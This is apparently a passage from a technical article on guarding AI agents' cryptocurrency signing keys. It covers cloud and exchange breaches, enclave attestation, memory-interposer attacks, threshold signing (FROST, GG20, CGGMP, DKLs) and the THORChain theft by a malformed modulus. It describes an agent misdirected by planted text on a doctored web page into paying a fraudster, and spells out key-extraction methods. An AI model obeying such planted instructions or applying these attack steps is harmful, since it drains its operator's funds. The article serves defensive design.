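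They spent several days exploring the cloud account. Existing access controls blocked several attempts to get permission to sign. Eventually they found a more privileged role that could manage policies, and used it "to modify the key's access policy directly, granting themselves signing authority".

At 02:21:35 UTC the attackers created 50 million USR against a deposit of $100,000. At 03:41 they created another 30 million. These times come from Live Bitcoin News' *Inside Resolv’s $25M Crypto Breach and the 80M USR Mint Attack*. Rekt puts the second deposit at $100,000 as well, for a total of $200,000, although it also repeats a figure of $300,000. CertiK and Halborn both give a range of $100,000 to $200,000.

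The attackers converted the tokens into a wrapped form that they could sell in larger amounts without pushing the price down as fast. They sold these on several exchanges for other dollar tokens, then bought ether. The price of USR on one exchange fell to 2.5 cents within 17 minutes after the attackers first created tokens, so the 80 million tokens brought in only about $25 million. Rekt traced about 11,408 ether, worth $24.3 million, to a single wallet. CertiK puts the total loss at $26.8 million.

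Resolv had a warning before the second batch. Live Bitcoin News says monitoring caught the first transaction in real time, while Index.vn says detection took about an hour, which would still have left about twenty minutes. But the team didn't pause the contracts until 05:16, almost three hours after the theft began. Pausing needed approval from several people, and Rekt blames much of the delay on collecting their signatures. The logs showed the attackers still active at 05:15, and the team revoked the stolen cloud credentials at 05:30.

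Other people's automated programs added to the damage by continuing to supply money to markets on Morpho, a lending platform, that still valued USR at about a dollar. Rekt counts $6.2 million supplied this way, nearly all of it from funds managed by one firm, whose program ran for about 90 minutes before anyone switched it off. No one had stolen a key from these programs. They kept following their rules after the price had changed too much for the rules to make sense, as a misdirected agent might.

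The key most likely stayed in KMS and the attackers used it through the service, although Halborn's phrase "compromised private key" suggests a copy. According to Resolv, the attackers tried repeatedly to gain permission to sign and finally rewrote the access policy to get it. They would have needed no permission if they had a copy of the key. KMS also has no function for exporting a signing key in plain form. The conclusion that the key stayed in KMS rests mainly on Resolv's own investigation. An imported key might have had a copy elsewhere, but nothing in the published accounts points to such a copy.

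Resolv lost the money even though the key stayed inside the hardware. A maximum in the contract would have limited even someone with full use of the key. If the contract had tied new tokens to the value of the deposit, two $100,000 deposits would have produced about 200,000 USR instead of 80 million. Resolv has since announced on-chain caps, a price check and automatic pausing. It also plans to replace the stored credentials in its software pipeline with OIDC, which lets a workflow prove its identity and receive short-lived access.

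An operator who uses a cloud key service can make the attackers' last step much harder. AWS does not let anyone change a key's policy from a different AWS account with the ordinary methods. The operator can therefore keep the key in a separate account, give the agent's account permission only to sign, and alert a person whenever someone edits the key policy. An intruder who takes over the agent's login could still do anything the agent can do, but no more.

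### When the right to install software is the right to sign

According to Binance's *Security Incident Update* of 30 October 2026, an attacker gained access to a service container, a packaged program running on Binance's systems, and submitted unauthorised withdrawals through it. The attacker did not need to rewrite a policy. The exchange put the impact at about $6.3 billion and said it had found no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked.

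The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises the fuller report that followed. In June the attackers infected a wallet-systems engineer's computer through a tampered installer he downloaded while setting up an AI coding tool. Binance noticed, replaced the machine and changed the credentials, but the attackers had learned who his colleagues were. In September they posed as company executives in a fake recruitment process and gave another employee a coding assignment that contained malware. On 20 October they used that employee's computer and an internal AI tool to take over two more engineers' devices, one of which had permission to deploy containers. Nine days later they deployed a container and ran the script that took the money. Binance says it has frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion.

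Whatever hardware held Binance's keys, the systems in front of them accepted requests from a program the attackers had installed. An agent's operator can easily have the same problem if the signer identifies the agent by a credential on the agent's server, because anyone who can install software on that server can use the credential. A more careful design would check which program sent the request, and enclaves offer a way to do that.

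### Attestation and the release of a key

The main enclave products differ in how much they isolate. Intel's SGX protects part of a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a server with others. AWS's Nitro Enclaves are small virtual machines that have no permanent storage or network connection of their own and communicate only with the server that started them. The host can start or stop any of these enclaves but is not supposed to be able to read their memory.

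*Attestation* is a signed statement about which code an enclave is running. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash of the code loaded into it, called a *measurement*. A change to the program, even by one byte, gives a different measurement. The hardware can then sign the measurement with a key whose certificate leads back to the processor's maker or, with Nitro, to AWS. A key service can use this statement to release a payment key to approved code only:

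1. The operator reviews the signing program, builds it, and records its measurement in the key service as a condition for access. The key service holds the payment key in encrypted form, or holds the key that decrypts it.

2. The enclave starts and creates a temporary key pair. It requests an attestation that contains both its measurement and the temporary public key.

3. The host passes the attestation to the key service, which checks the signature and compares the measurement with the approved value.

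4. If they match, the key service encrypts the payment key to the temporary public key. The host carries the result back without being able to read it.

5. The enclave decrypts the payment key and holds it in memory. When a transaction arrives, the program decodes it, applies the policy, computes the hash and signs.

If an attacker installed his own program on the host, as happened at Binance, that program would have a different measurement and would not receive the key. The attacker could still send requests to the approved program, but it would check each one against the policy. An enclave is therefore a good place for a co-signer if the policy is sound.

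Attestation identifies the program but does not show that it is correct, so an approved program can still contain bugs. The condition in step 1 is usually a line in an access policy, and anyone who can edit that policy can approve a different program. The operator therefore has to protect the approved measurement from unauthorized changes at least as well as it protects the key.

The enclave also relies on its host for most of its information about the outside world. Suppose the program allows 5,000 dollars of spending a day and stores the running total in an encrypted file on the host's disk. The host cannot read or alter the total, but it can restart the enclave and supply yesterday's file, and the program will then allow another 5,000 dollars. To prevent this, the program needs a counter that the host can't roll back, for example in a separate service or in a smart account on the blockchain.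 Prices and the time of day have the same problem if they come from the host.

### Attacks on enclave memory

In step 5, the payment key sits in a server's main memory, which is encrypted but lacks an HSM's tamper sensors. In 2025 academic researchers published three attacks on that encryption. Each uses an *interposer*, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket. The attacker therefore has to open the server, and also needs control of its operating system. Someone who misdirects an agent with planted text has neither kind of access, but a data centre employee might have both.

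Researchers led from KU Leuven built Battering RAM, an attack on servers with DDR4 memory that uses a board costing about $50. The board behaves normally while the server starts up and checks its memory, then redirects memory addresses so that attackers can reach an enclave's encrypted data through an address they control. On Intel's SGX, the researchers could read and change the enclave's data unencrypted, because these servers encrypt all enclave memory under one key. On AMD's SEV-SNP, they defeated attestation, so an altered virtual machine could pass as the approved one.

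WireTap, from researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only listens. They slowed down the DDR4 memory of an SGX server and recorded its traffic with second-hand equipment, for less than $1,000 in all. The weakness is that Intel's memory encryption is deterministic: the same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted bytes. The researchers could therefore recognise particular values while the processor was computing a signature, and so recover *k*, a random number that the signer must use once and keep secret. In ECDSA, the signature scheme that Ethereum accounts also use, a signature is a pair of numbers (*r*, *s*). If *h* is the hash of the message and *n* is a public constant of the curve, anyone who learns *k* can compute the private key:

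*d* = (*s*·*k* − *h*) / *r* mod *n*

They used this method to extract the key an SGX machine uses to sign attestations. In October 2025, a team that included some of the same researchers published TEE.fail, which extended the method to newer DDR5 memory and to Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. The team extracted attestation keys from Intel machines and an ordinary ECDSA signing key from software inside an AMD-protected virtual machine. An agent's payment key held in such a virtual machine would be open to the same attack.

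Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this sort, which is consistent with what they had promised, and AMD said it did not plan a fix. This limitation matters for attestation because the signed statement does not show where a server is or who has opened it. A thief can buy a server, extract its attestation key at home, and use the key to sign a false statement that the approved program is running in an enclave there. If the key service accepts any genuine processor with the right measurement, it will send him the payment key without his ever going near the operator's machines.

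Operators can block that route by accepting attestations only from particular machines in data centres whose owner they have reason to trust. They can also keep the payment key in an HSM and use the enclave only to check transactions and request signatures. Someone who reads the enclave's memory could then steal its login to the HSM but not the key, and the operator can cancel the login.

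## Splitting the key between several machines

An HSM and an enclave both keep the whole key in one place, so one flaw can expose it. Examples include the predictable random numbers in Coinkite's wallets and the weakness in memory encryption that a $50 circuit board exploited. Threshold signing protects against this because no machine ever holds the whole key.

Splitting the key also lets the operator add a check that the agent cannot skip, because a machine outside the agent's control can refuse to take part in signing. The cryptography does not supply this check, and an operator can easily split the key and wrongly believe the check is in place.

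### Sharing a secret

Adi Shamir published the standard method for splitting a secret in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through any single point. The secret is the height where a line crosses the vertical axis, and each party gets one other point on the line.

This small example uses whole numbers modulo 11, which means dividing every result by 11 and keeping the remainder. Real keys work the same way with a modulus of about 256 bits. Suppose the secret *x* is 7 and the randomly chosen slope is 3. The line is *f*(*z*) = 7 + 3*z*, and the secret is *f*(0). Party 1 gets *f*(1), which is 10. Party 2 gets 2, the remainder when 7 + 6 = 13 is divided by 11, and party 3 gets 5, the remainder from 7 + 9 = 16.

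Party 1 now knows that the secret plus the slope equals 10. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the slope was random, so the share rules out none of them, however much computing power Party 1 has. For a threshold of three, the method uses a parabola instead of a line, and each further increase in the threshold raises the polynomial's degree by one.

Any two parties can recover the secret by multiplying each share by a weight and adding the results. The weights depend only on which parties take part. For parties 1 and 3, they are 3/(3 − 1) and 1/(1 − 3). Dividing by 2 modulo 11 means multiplying by 6, since 2·6 = 12 equals 1 modulo 11, so the weights are 7 and 5. The weighted sum is 7·10 + 5·5 = 95, which equals the secret, 7, modulo 11.

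People use secret sharing in this way for backups, but it is a poor way for an agent to sign. The machine that collected the shares would hold the whole key every time the agent signed, and malware on that machine could copy it. In threshold signing, each party computes with its share on its own machine and sends out only the result.

### Creating a key that nobody has held

The simplest way to create the shares uses a *dealer*, who generates the key, splits it and hands out the shares. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) describes this method in an appendix. Everyone has to trust the dealer to use good random numbers, keep the key secret and delete it afterwards. Nobody else can verify the deletion, and it can easily fail, as it did when eMudhra's script left copies of keys in an ordinary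 computer's memory.

*Distributed key generation* avoids the dealer. Each party chooses a random line of its own and sends every other party one point on it. Each party then adds up the values it has, including the one from its own line:

| Line | Value for party 1 | Value for party 2 | Value for party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 chooses 2 + 5*z* | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Party 2 chooses 4 + *z* | 5 | 6 | 7 |
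| Party 3 chooses 1 + 8*z* | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Sum modulo 11: the key share | 10 | 2 | 5 |

The shares are the same as before, because the three lines add up to 7 + 3*z*, but no machine has seen that line or held the 7. If even one party chose its line at random and kept it secret, the others cannot predict the key, so a Coinkite-style flaw in one machine would no longer be enough to make the key predictable.

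The parties also need a public key, which on a real blockchain is a point on an elliptic curve. The powers of 2 modulo 23 can stand in for the curve here, since they repeat after exactly 11 steps. The public key is then 2⁷ = 128, which is 13 modulo 23. The parties can compute it without knowing the 7 by publishing 2², 2⁴ and 2¹, which are 4, 16 and 2, and multiplying them to get 128 again. With real key sizes, nobody can work backwards from the published values to the exponents.

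A dishonest party could send out points that don't lie on one line. To expose this, each party also publishes 2 raised to its slope. Party 1 publishes 4 for its constant and 2⁵ = 9 for its slope. Party 3, which received a 6, checks that 2⁶ equals 4·9³ modulo 23, and both are 18.

A party that published its value last could choose it to cancel out the others, leaving a public key whose private key it knew. In *Threshold ECDSA with an Offline Recovery Party*, Battagliola, Longo and colleagues (2020) prevent this by having the parties exchange *commitments*, which fix each value before anyone reveals it. Each party then gives a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that it knows its own secret without disclosing it.

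### A signature from two shares

Schnorr signatures are the easiest to split. Solana uses a variant called Ed25519, and Bitcoin has accepted Schnorr signatures since 2021. A signer with the whole private key *x* chooses a secret random number *k*, publishes *R* = 2ᵏ, and hashes *R*, the public key and the message to get a *challenge* *c*. The signature consists of *R* and *s* = *k* + *c*·*x*. Cryptographers call *k* a nonce, but it is unrelated to the transaction counter of the same name.

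The formula adds two secrets and multiplies one of them by a public number. Two parties can therefore each compute a part, and the parts add up to *s*. Parties 1 and 3 would proceed as follows:

1. Party 1 chooses the nonce 4 and publishes 2⁴ = 16. Party 3 chooses 9 and publishes 2⁹, which leaves 6 modulo 23. The product of 16 and 6 leaves 4, so *R* = 4.

2. Both parties hash *R*, the public key 13 and the message. Suppose the challenge is 3.

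3. Party 1 computes its nonce plus the challenge times its weight times its share: 4 + 3·7·10 = 214, which leaves 5 modulo 11. Party 3 computes 9 + 3·5·5 = 84, which leaves 7.

4. Either party adds the parts. 5 + 7 = 12, which leaves *s* = 1.

Anyone can verify the signature by checking that 2ˢ equals *R*·13ᶜ modulo 23. The left side is 2¹ = 2. On the right, 13³ is 12 modulo 23, and 4·12 = 48, which is 2 modulo 23. The check is the same as for a signature from a single key, so a blockchain needs no special support for threshold signing. The signature doesn't reveal that parties 1 and 3 signed rather than parties 1 and 2, so an operator who wants to know has to rely on the signers' logs.

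The nonce hides party 1's share when party 1 sends out the 5, but only if the nonce is used once. Suppose party 1 used the nonce 4 again and the challenge was 8. Its new part would be 4 + 8·7·10 = 564, which is 3 modulo 11. Subtracting the new part from the old one cancels the nonce and leaves 2 = (3 − 8)·7·share modulo 11, and the only solution is the share itself, 10. A signer must therefore delete each nonce after use. Restoring a server from a snapshot is dangerous because it may bring back a nonce that the server has already used.

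### What FROST adds

The protocol above is unsafe if an attacker controls one of the parties and can open many signing sessions at once. In each session he waits for the honest party's public nonce value before choosing his own, and his choice affects the challenge. By coordinating his choices, he can make the challenges for many approved transactions add up to the challenge for a transaction that the honest party never saw. The honest party's parts of the approved signatures then add up to a valid part for the forged transaction. An agent that pays several suppliers at once would routinely have parallel sessions open.

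FROST, which Connolly and colleagues specify in a document known as RFC 9591, prevents this by giving each signer two nonces per signature, *d* and *e*. The signer combines them as *d* + *ρ*·*e*, where the *binding factor* *ρ* is a hash of the public key, the message, all the signers' public nonce values and the signer's number. Party 1's nonce of 4 could come from *d* = 1, *e* = 7 and *ρ* = 2, because 1 + 2·7 = 15 leaves 4. The rest of the calculation stays the same:

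*s*ᵢ = *d*ᵢ + *ρ*ᵢ·*e*ᵢ + *c*·*λ*ᵢ·*x*ᵢ

Here *λ*ᵢ is the party's weight and *x*ᵢ its share. If an attacker changes his nonce value or the message, every binding factor changes unpredictably. The honest party's effective nonce then changes unpredictably too, so the attacker can no longer plan how parts from different sessions will add up.

Signing takes two rounds. The signers first publish their nonce values, then receive the message with everyone's values and return their parts of the signature. A *coordinator* chooses the signers, passes messages between them and adds the parts together. It needs no secrets, and the security proof holds even if an attacker controls both the coordinator and fewer signers than the threshold, so the agent's own server can do this job.

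Connolly and colleagues warn against deriving the nonce from only the key and the message in threshold signing. Single-key Ed25519 software normally does this so that a bad random number generator cannot cause a repeated nonce. In a threshold protocol, however, it lets a dishonest signer extract the key. He requests a signature on the same message twice, changing his own nonce each time, and the honest signer uses the same nonce for two different challenges. FROST signers instead generate each nonce by hashing fresh random bytes together with their key share.

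A single signer can also stop FROST from producing a signature by staying silent or sending a wrong part. The coordinator can identify a wrong part by checking it against that signer's public value. Party 1's public value is 2¹⁰ = 12 modulo 23, and the check is 2⁵ = 16·12¹⁰ modulo 23, where the exponent 10 is the challenge times the weight, modulo 11. Both sides equal 9, so the part passes. If a part fails, completing the payment still requires another willing signer.

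RFC 9591 is an informational document from a research group, not an official Internet standard. It does not cover key generation, so two products advertised as using FROST may create their keys in quite different ways.

### Why ECDSA is harder

Ordinary Ethereum accounts accept only ECDSA signatures, so FROST does not work for them. An ECDSA signer computes

*s* = *k*⁻¹·(*m* + *r*·*x*)

where *m* is the hash of the transaction, *r* is a public number derived from the nonce, and *x* is the private key. (The formula for stealing a key from enclave memory, given earlier, is this one rearranged, with *d* for the key and *h* for the hash.) The trouble is that *k* and *x* are both secret, both split between the parties, and multiplied together.

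With the same numbers as before, party 1's share times its weight is 70, which leaves 4. Party 3's is 25, which leaves 3. These weighted shares add up to the key, 7. If the parties hold nonce parts 4 and 9, multiplying the nonce by the key gives four terms:

(4 + 9)·(4 + 3) = 4·4 + 4·3 + 9·4 + 9·3

Party 1 can compute 4·4 by itself, and party 3 can compute 9·3. But 4·3 and 9·4 each need one secret from each party. Party 3 cannot send its nonce part, because party 1 would then know the whole nonce and could compute the private key from the finished signature.

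The inverse *k*⁻¹ is another problem, since the inverse of a sum is not the sum of the inverses. *Why threshold ECDSA is trickier than it looks*, by the security firm zkSecurity, explains how the CGGMP protocol deals with this. The parties let *k* stand for the inverse of the nonce, which changes the formula to *s* = *k*·*m* + *r*·*k*·*x*. They still need the curve point *R* = *k*⁻¹·*G*, so they create another shared random number, *γ*. They publish *γ*·*G* and the product *k*·*γ*, which reveals nothing about *k* because *γ* is random. Anyone can then invert *k*·*γ* and multiply the result by *γ*·*G* to get *R*. This avoids inverting a secret, but the parties must now compute two products of shared secrets, *k*·*γ* and *k*·*x*.

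### Turning a product into a sum

The parties solve this by converting each mixed product into a sum. One party starts with *a* and the other with *b*. They end with random-looking numbers *α* and *β* such that *ab* = *α* + *β*, and neither learns the other's secret. Each then adds its number to the terms it could compute alone.

One way to do this is *Paillier encryption*, which allows some arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their sum, and raising an encrypted number to the power *b* gives an encryption of *b* times the original. Battagliola and colleagues describe the conversion, which here computes 9·4:

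1. Party 3 encrypts its nonce part, 9, with its own Paillier key and sends the result to party 1.

2. Party 1 raises the encrypted number to the power of 4, its weighted share, so that it now contains 36. It adds a random mask, say 6, and sends back an encryption of 42.

3. Party 3 decrypts 42 and keeps the remainder modulo 11, which is 9. Party 1 keeps −6, which is 5 modulo 11.

The sum 9 + 5 = 14 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 11, and so does 36. The mask in this example is far too small to hide the other number. Party 3 knows that 42 is 9 times an unknown number plus a mask, and if masks run only from 0 to 10, the unknown number must be 4. According to zkSecurity, CGGMP uses 1,280-bit masks and a 2,048-bit Paillier modulus for 256-bit secrets.

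A dishonest party 3 could defeat even a good mask by encrypting a very large number in place of its nonce part. If it encrypted 1,000, and party 1 multiplied that by its secret 4 and added a mask of 6, party 3 would decrypt 4,006 and read off the 4. The parties must therefore attach zero-knowledge proofs that their numbers lie in the permitted range and that they used the same secrets throughout. These proofs account for much of the work and complexity of Paillier-based protocols, and a programmer who omits one can expose the key even though every signature still verifies.

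Two protocols by Rosario Gennaro and Steven Goldfeder, GG18 (2018) and GG20 (2020), use this conversion. CertiK describes Binance's open-source version of GG18, which takes nine rounds of messages. *One Round Threshold ECDSA with Identifiable Abort* (Gennaro and Goldfeder, 2020), which introduced GG20, needs only one round once the message is known and makes it possible to prove which party caused a failed signature. CGGMP21 takes four rounds and needs the message only in the last.

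The DKLs protocols, named after their authors' initials, replace Paillier encryption with *oblivious transfer*. In an oblivious transfer, a sender offers two values and a receiver chooses one, without learning the other or revealing the choice to the sender. A conversion uses one transfer for each binary digit of a secret.

To compute 9·4 this way, party 3 picks the random masks 3, 8, 1 and 5. In each of four transfers, it offers a choice between the mask alone and the mask plus 9 times 1, 2, 4 or 8, in that order. Party 1's number is 4, so it takes the second option only in the third transfer, where it gets 1 + 36 = 37, which is 4 modulo 11. It receives 3, 8, 4 and 5, which add up to 20, or 9 modulo 11. Party 3 keeps minus the sum of its masks, −17, which is 5 modulo 11. The two numbers again add up to 3 modulo 11. For 256-bit secrets, the parties need at least 256 transfers, plus checks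 against cheating. They send more data than with Paillier but avoid its heavy arithmetic on large numbers.

The choice of protocol also affects which assumptions the scheme's security depends on. Battagliola and colleagues adapted GG18, and their security proof assumes that a problem related to factoring large numbers is hard. Someone who solved that problem might obtain the key shares even if ECDSA itself remained secure. *Threshold ECDSA from ECDSA Assumptions* (Doerner, Kondi and colleagues, 2019) extended an earlier two-signer scheme to any threshold without adding that assumption. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Threshold Signatures* (2023), the extended protocol relies on the computational Diffie-Hellman assumption, which is that nobody given *a*·*G* and *b*·*G* can feasibly compute *ab*·*G*. The survey also says that the protocol takes log *t* + 6 rounds for *t* signers, or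 eight rounds for four signers. *Threshold ECDSA in Three Rounds* (Doerner, Kondi and colleagues, 2023) reduced this to three rounds for any number of signers.

| Protocol | How it converts products | Rounds of messages | Assumptions behind the conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GG18 | Paillier encryption | Nine in Binance's version | Problems related to factoring |
| GG20 | Paillier encryption | One after the message is known, plus preparation | Problems related to factoring |
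| CGGMP21 | Paillier encryption | Four, of which three can precede the message | Problems related to factoring |
| DKLs (2019) | Oblivious transfer | log *t* + 6 | Diffie-Hellman on a curve such as ECDSA's |
| DKLs (2023) | Oblivious transfer | Three | Secure commitments and oblivious transfer |

An operator with only two active signers should check how many dishonest signers each protocol can tolerate. The slides *threshold ecdsa learnings*, by Doerner, Kondi and colleagues, distinguish protocols that need an honest majority from those that need only one honest party. If an agent signs with one co-signer and an attacker takes over the agent's server, half the signers are dishonest, so a protocol that needs an honest majority is unsuitable. All five protocols in the table are meant to withstand this attack, although a dishonest signer can still prevent a signature. GG20's ability to identify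 the culprit matters less with two signers, since the honest one already knows who cheated.

Payments are faster if the signers complete most of the rounds before there is a transaction to sign. In *CGGMP21 In Rust At Last*, the wallet technology company Dfns describes its software for doing this, which produces *presignatures*. Each signer can then produce its part of the signature without exchanging further messages. A presignature contains a nonce, so using one for two different transactions would reveal the key. Presigning also means that the co-signer does most of its work before seeing the payment, which is harmless if it still checks the payment before releasing its part of the signature.

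### Where the agent fits

A common arrangement splits the key into three shares with a threshold of two. The agent's server holds one share, an automated co-signer on a separate system holds another, and the third stays offline for recovery. In the example, the agent would be party 1, the co-signer party 3 and the recovery holder party 2.

| Shares in use | Purpose | Does the co-signer's policy apply? |
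|---|---|---|
| Agent and co-signer | Everyday payments | Yes |
| Agent and recovery | Moving the funds if the co-signer's share is lost | No |
| Co-signer and recovery | Moving the funds if the agent's share is lost or stolen | Yes, unless its administrator changes it |

The agent and the recovery holder can together sign anything without the co-signer. If the operator leaves the recovery share in a cloud folder that the agent's server can read, a thief who breaks into that server gets two shares and can compute the whole key. If one company runs the co-signer and also stores the recovery share for its customers, that company can spend the funds alone, so the operator is relying on its honesty and security.

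Keeping the third share offline is difficult because distributed key generation normally requires every party to take part. Battagliola and colleagues designed their protocol for this situation, though not for agents. Their example is a bank willing to guard a recovery share but not to join the enrolment of every new customer. The recovery holder publishes an encryption key once and goes offline. The other two parties then create the signing key without the holder's involvement.

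They can do this because two points also determine the recovery holder's line. Each active party secretly chooses one of those points, so neither knows both or can compute the recovery holder's contribution to the key. Each party encrypts its chosen point for the recovery holder, together with the point the holder should receive from that party's own line, and both parties store both encrypted packages. If either party disappears, the other can deliver everything the recovery holder needs to sign. An offline holder cannot check the packages when the parties create them, so it makes sense to test a recovery with a small balance before putting a large one in the account.

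The operator should also check who administers the machines. If the agent and the co-signer run in one cloud account, an intruder who gains administrator rights there, as the attackers did at Resolv, may be able to take both shares and meet the threshold of two after breaking into only one system.

### A co-signer that approves everything

Suppose the weather-data company installs this arrangement and sets its co-signer to help sign whatever the agent requests. The agent then reads the supplier's doctored web page and requests a payment of 990 dollars to the fraudster's address. This transaction has a different hash from the genuine one, so the challenge in the toy protocol might be 8 instead of 3. With a fresh nonce of 2, the co-signer computes 2 + 8·5·5 = 202, which leaves a remainder of 4, and returns that remainder. The amount and the recipient affect this calculation only through the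 hash, so a fraudulent payment is no harder to sign than a genuine one.

In everyday use, the account can sign only transactions that the agent requests and the co-signer approves. The co-signer therefore restrains a misdirected agent only by refusing some of its requests. If the co-signer approves every transaction, the agent can do as much with the account as if it held the whole key.

Such a co-signer still gives some protection if the agent is compromised. A thief who copies the agent's share cannot sign without the co-signer, and the operator can stop him by setting the co-signer to reject the agent's requests. Until then, he can drain the account. An HSM with an open session gives about the same protection with a simpler setup.

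Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check what they sign, so that they do not become "signing oracles for arbitrary messages", and give cryptocurrency payments as an example. This check is easier with FROST than with threshold ECDSA. A FROST signer receives the complete message as part of the protocol, so a co-signer on Solana always has the whole transaction. An ECDSA protocol needs only the hash, so the operator has to make the co-signer require the full transaction and compute the hash itself.

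### Running several copies of the agent

If the second share holder has to judge payments, it could run a second copy of the agent. *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, a post on a research forum for Ethereum developers, proposes that the user split a private key among several servers, each running its own copy of the agent. The copies agree on a transaction through a consensus procedure, and the servers then sign it with a threshold protocol. The post describes this as more practical than several alternatives, despite the cost of running the agent many times.

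The proposal is meant to protect against someone taking over a server, and it does so reasonably well. With three copies and a threshold of two, an attacker who controls one server can propose a theft but needs another copy to agree. Using a separate API router for each copy would also help against the altered tool calls that Liu and colleagues found, because a malicious router would reach only one copy. Distributed key generation would improve the proposal, since a user who splits an existing key is a dealer and has held the whole key.

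Splitting the key between copies of an agent does much less against misdirection, because the copies share a model, instructions and usually sources of information. Suppose, for illustration, that a planted instruction has a 10% chance of fooling one copy. If three copies failed independently, the chance that at least two would approve the theft would be 3·0.1² − 2·0.1³, or 2.8%. If whatever fools one copy fools them all, the chance stays at 10%, and the operator has paid for three agents without reducing the risk. The true figure for identical copies probably lies between these two, but it seems likely to be much closer to 10% when they all read the same doctored page. An attacker can also rewrite the page and try again until it works.

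An attacker who already controls one of the three servers needs to fool only one of the two remaining copies of the agent. If each copy has a 10% chance of being fooled, independently of the other, the attacker's chance of success is 1 − 0.9² = 19% per attempt. That is higher than the 10% chance of fooling a single uncompromised agent, but far better for the operator than running a lone agent whose compromised server gives the attacker the whole key.

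The copies also have to agree, but Alqithami notes that a language model's outputs can vary between runs on identical inputs. Honest copies may therefore choose different amounts or times to trade, and the servers will then sign nothing. The operator can reduce these disagreements by giving every copy the same data and removing the randomness from the model's output, but both measures also make the copies more likely to make the same mistake. Alternatively, the operator could let one copy propose a transaction and ask the others only to accept or reject it, but a copy that reads the same false payment details would have no basis for rejecting it.

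Different models with different sources of information would fail together less often, especially if one received only the original invoice and the proposed transaction, which would make its review more independent. For a payment to a new address, a co-signer that checks a fixed list of recipients costs less to run, and text on a web page can't make it approve an address that isn't on the list.

In another design suggested in the same forum post, the server proves cryptographically that the published agent code produced each transaction, and the user's device signs only after checking the proof. This would expose an attacker who replaced the agent's code, but it wouldn't catch a misdirected agent, because that agent still runs the published code and its harmful transactions would come with valid proofs.

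## Checking a threshold signing implementation

An attacker who takes over the agent's server gets one key share, but the co-signer still applies its policy to every payment he requests. However, he can also break the signing protocol by sending the co-signer malformed numbers. If the co-signer's software fails to reject them, its replies can gradually reveal its key share, until the attacker can compute the whole key and sign without the co-signer. A misdirected agent does not create this danger, because its server still runs the operator's signing software.

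Researchers had demonstrated such attacks for several years before somebody used one to steal about $10.7 million in May 2026.

### The THORChain theft

THORChain is a network for exchanging cryptocurrency on one blockchain for cryptocurrency on another. Its validators hold the funds in vaults, each with its own threshold key. Anyone who deposits enough of the network's token, RUNE, can become a validator. A vault with 18 validators needs 12 of them to sign.

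In the first of three reports on the theft, THORChain (2026) traces it to 1 May, when someone calling himself Dinosauruss joined the developers' chat and asked how to get a node into the network. THORChain presumes that he was the attacker. On 13 May a new node with a deposit of about 635,000 RUNE became a validator. The network placed it at random in one of five vaults, and that vault was empty two days later.

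The second report, also by THORChain (2026), explains what the node did in between. The node made signing rounds fail 864 times over two and a half days. Each failure brought a small penalty and looked ordinary, since validators often go offline or miss a deadline. But each one also revealed something about the other validators' key shares. The attacker eventually used this information to compute the vault's private key and signed the transfers himself.

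### How a malformed modulus reveals a share

THORChain used GG20, which relies on the Paillier conversion described earlier. One party sends an encrypted number, and the other returns a multiple of it plus a random mask. The result wraps around at *N*, a number in the first party's public key. *N* should be the product of two primes of about 1,024 bits each, but the attacker's *N* was the product of 17 primes just above 65,536 and one prime of 1,776 bits.

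The third report from THORChain, published in August 2026, illustrates the consequence with small numbers. Suppose *N* is 3·5·7 = 105 and an honest validator's secret is 23. The attacker encrypts 35, which is 105 divided by 3. Modulo 105, 35 times any integer is 0, 35 or 70, depending only on the integer's remainder when divided by 3. The validator computes 35·23, adds a mask of 11 and returns 816, which is 81 modulo 105. If the attacker knows that the mask is below 35, he can tell that 81 is 70 plus a mask of 11. Since 70 is 2·35, he learns that the secret leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.

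He repeats this with 21 and 15 and learns that the secret leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 and 2 when divided by 7. The only number below 105 with all three remainders is 23. With the real modulus, remainders for 16 of the small primes were enough to determine a 256-bit secret.

THORChain's software did check that *N* was 2,048 bits long, had no prime factor below 1,000, and came with a proof that no prime factor appeared twice. The attacker's number met all three conditions.

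Two other protections should still have stopped him. The first was the mask, which in THORChain's version could be almost as large as *N*. In the example, a mask of 46 gives the reply 11. This could mean a remainder of 0 with a mask of 11, a remainder of 1 with a mask of 81, or a remainder of 2 with a mask of 46, so the attacker learns nothing. However, the validator also had to prove that its numbers were valid, and the proof included

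challenge · mask + *γ*

where the challenge is public and *γ* is a random number meant to hide the mask. The software chose *γ* from too small a range. If the challenge is 100 and *γ* is 350, the result is 4,950. Dividing by 100 gives 49.5, and 46 is the only one of the three possible masks that fits. The remainder is therefore 2.

The second protection was a *range proof*, in which each party shows that its encrypted number is small enough. An honest party's number has about 256 bits, while the attacker's had about 2,031. One term of the proof, *Z*, is a commitment that ties the proof to the encrypted number. THORChain's software accepted *Z* = 1, which has no effect on the other terms because 1 raised to any power is 1. The attacker could then try different values until the rest of the proof passed, which took about a second on a laptop for each prime.

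This exchange happens in the second of seven rounds. The attacker made the third round fail, so the validators tried to sign the same transaction again and gave him another set of remainders.

### Why the flaws were still there

THORChain ran version 0.1.6 of its own copy of tss-lib, Binance's threshold signing library. Binance had fixed two of the three flaws in August 2023 and the third in 2024. GitLab's *GMS-2023-2159* (2023), a public advisory, warned that a participant with a malformed modulus could steal key shares in as few as sixteen signing attempts. Averlon's *GHSA-h24c-6p6p-m3vx* lists the same flaw in another project's copy of the library as critical, with the maximum severity score of 10.

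THORChain's security team rated it as low risk. Because the masks were large, the attacks known at the time required guessing a remainder, with about a 1 in 131,000 chance of success per signing session. An attacker would have needed millions of conspicuous attempts. The team checked again in late 2025 and reached the same conclusion. The estimate was reasonable for the malformed modulus alone, but it depended on the mask and the range proof working properly.

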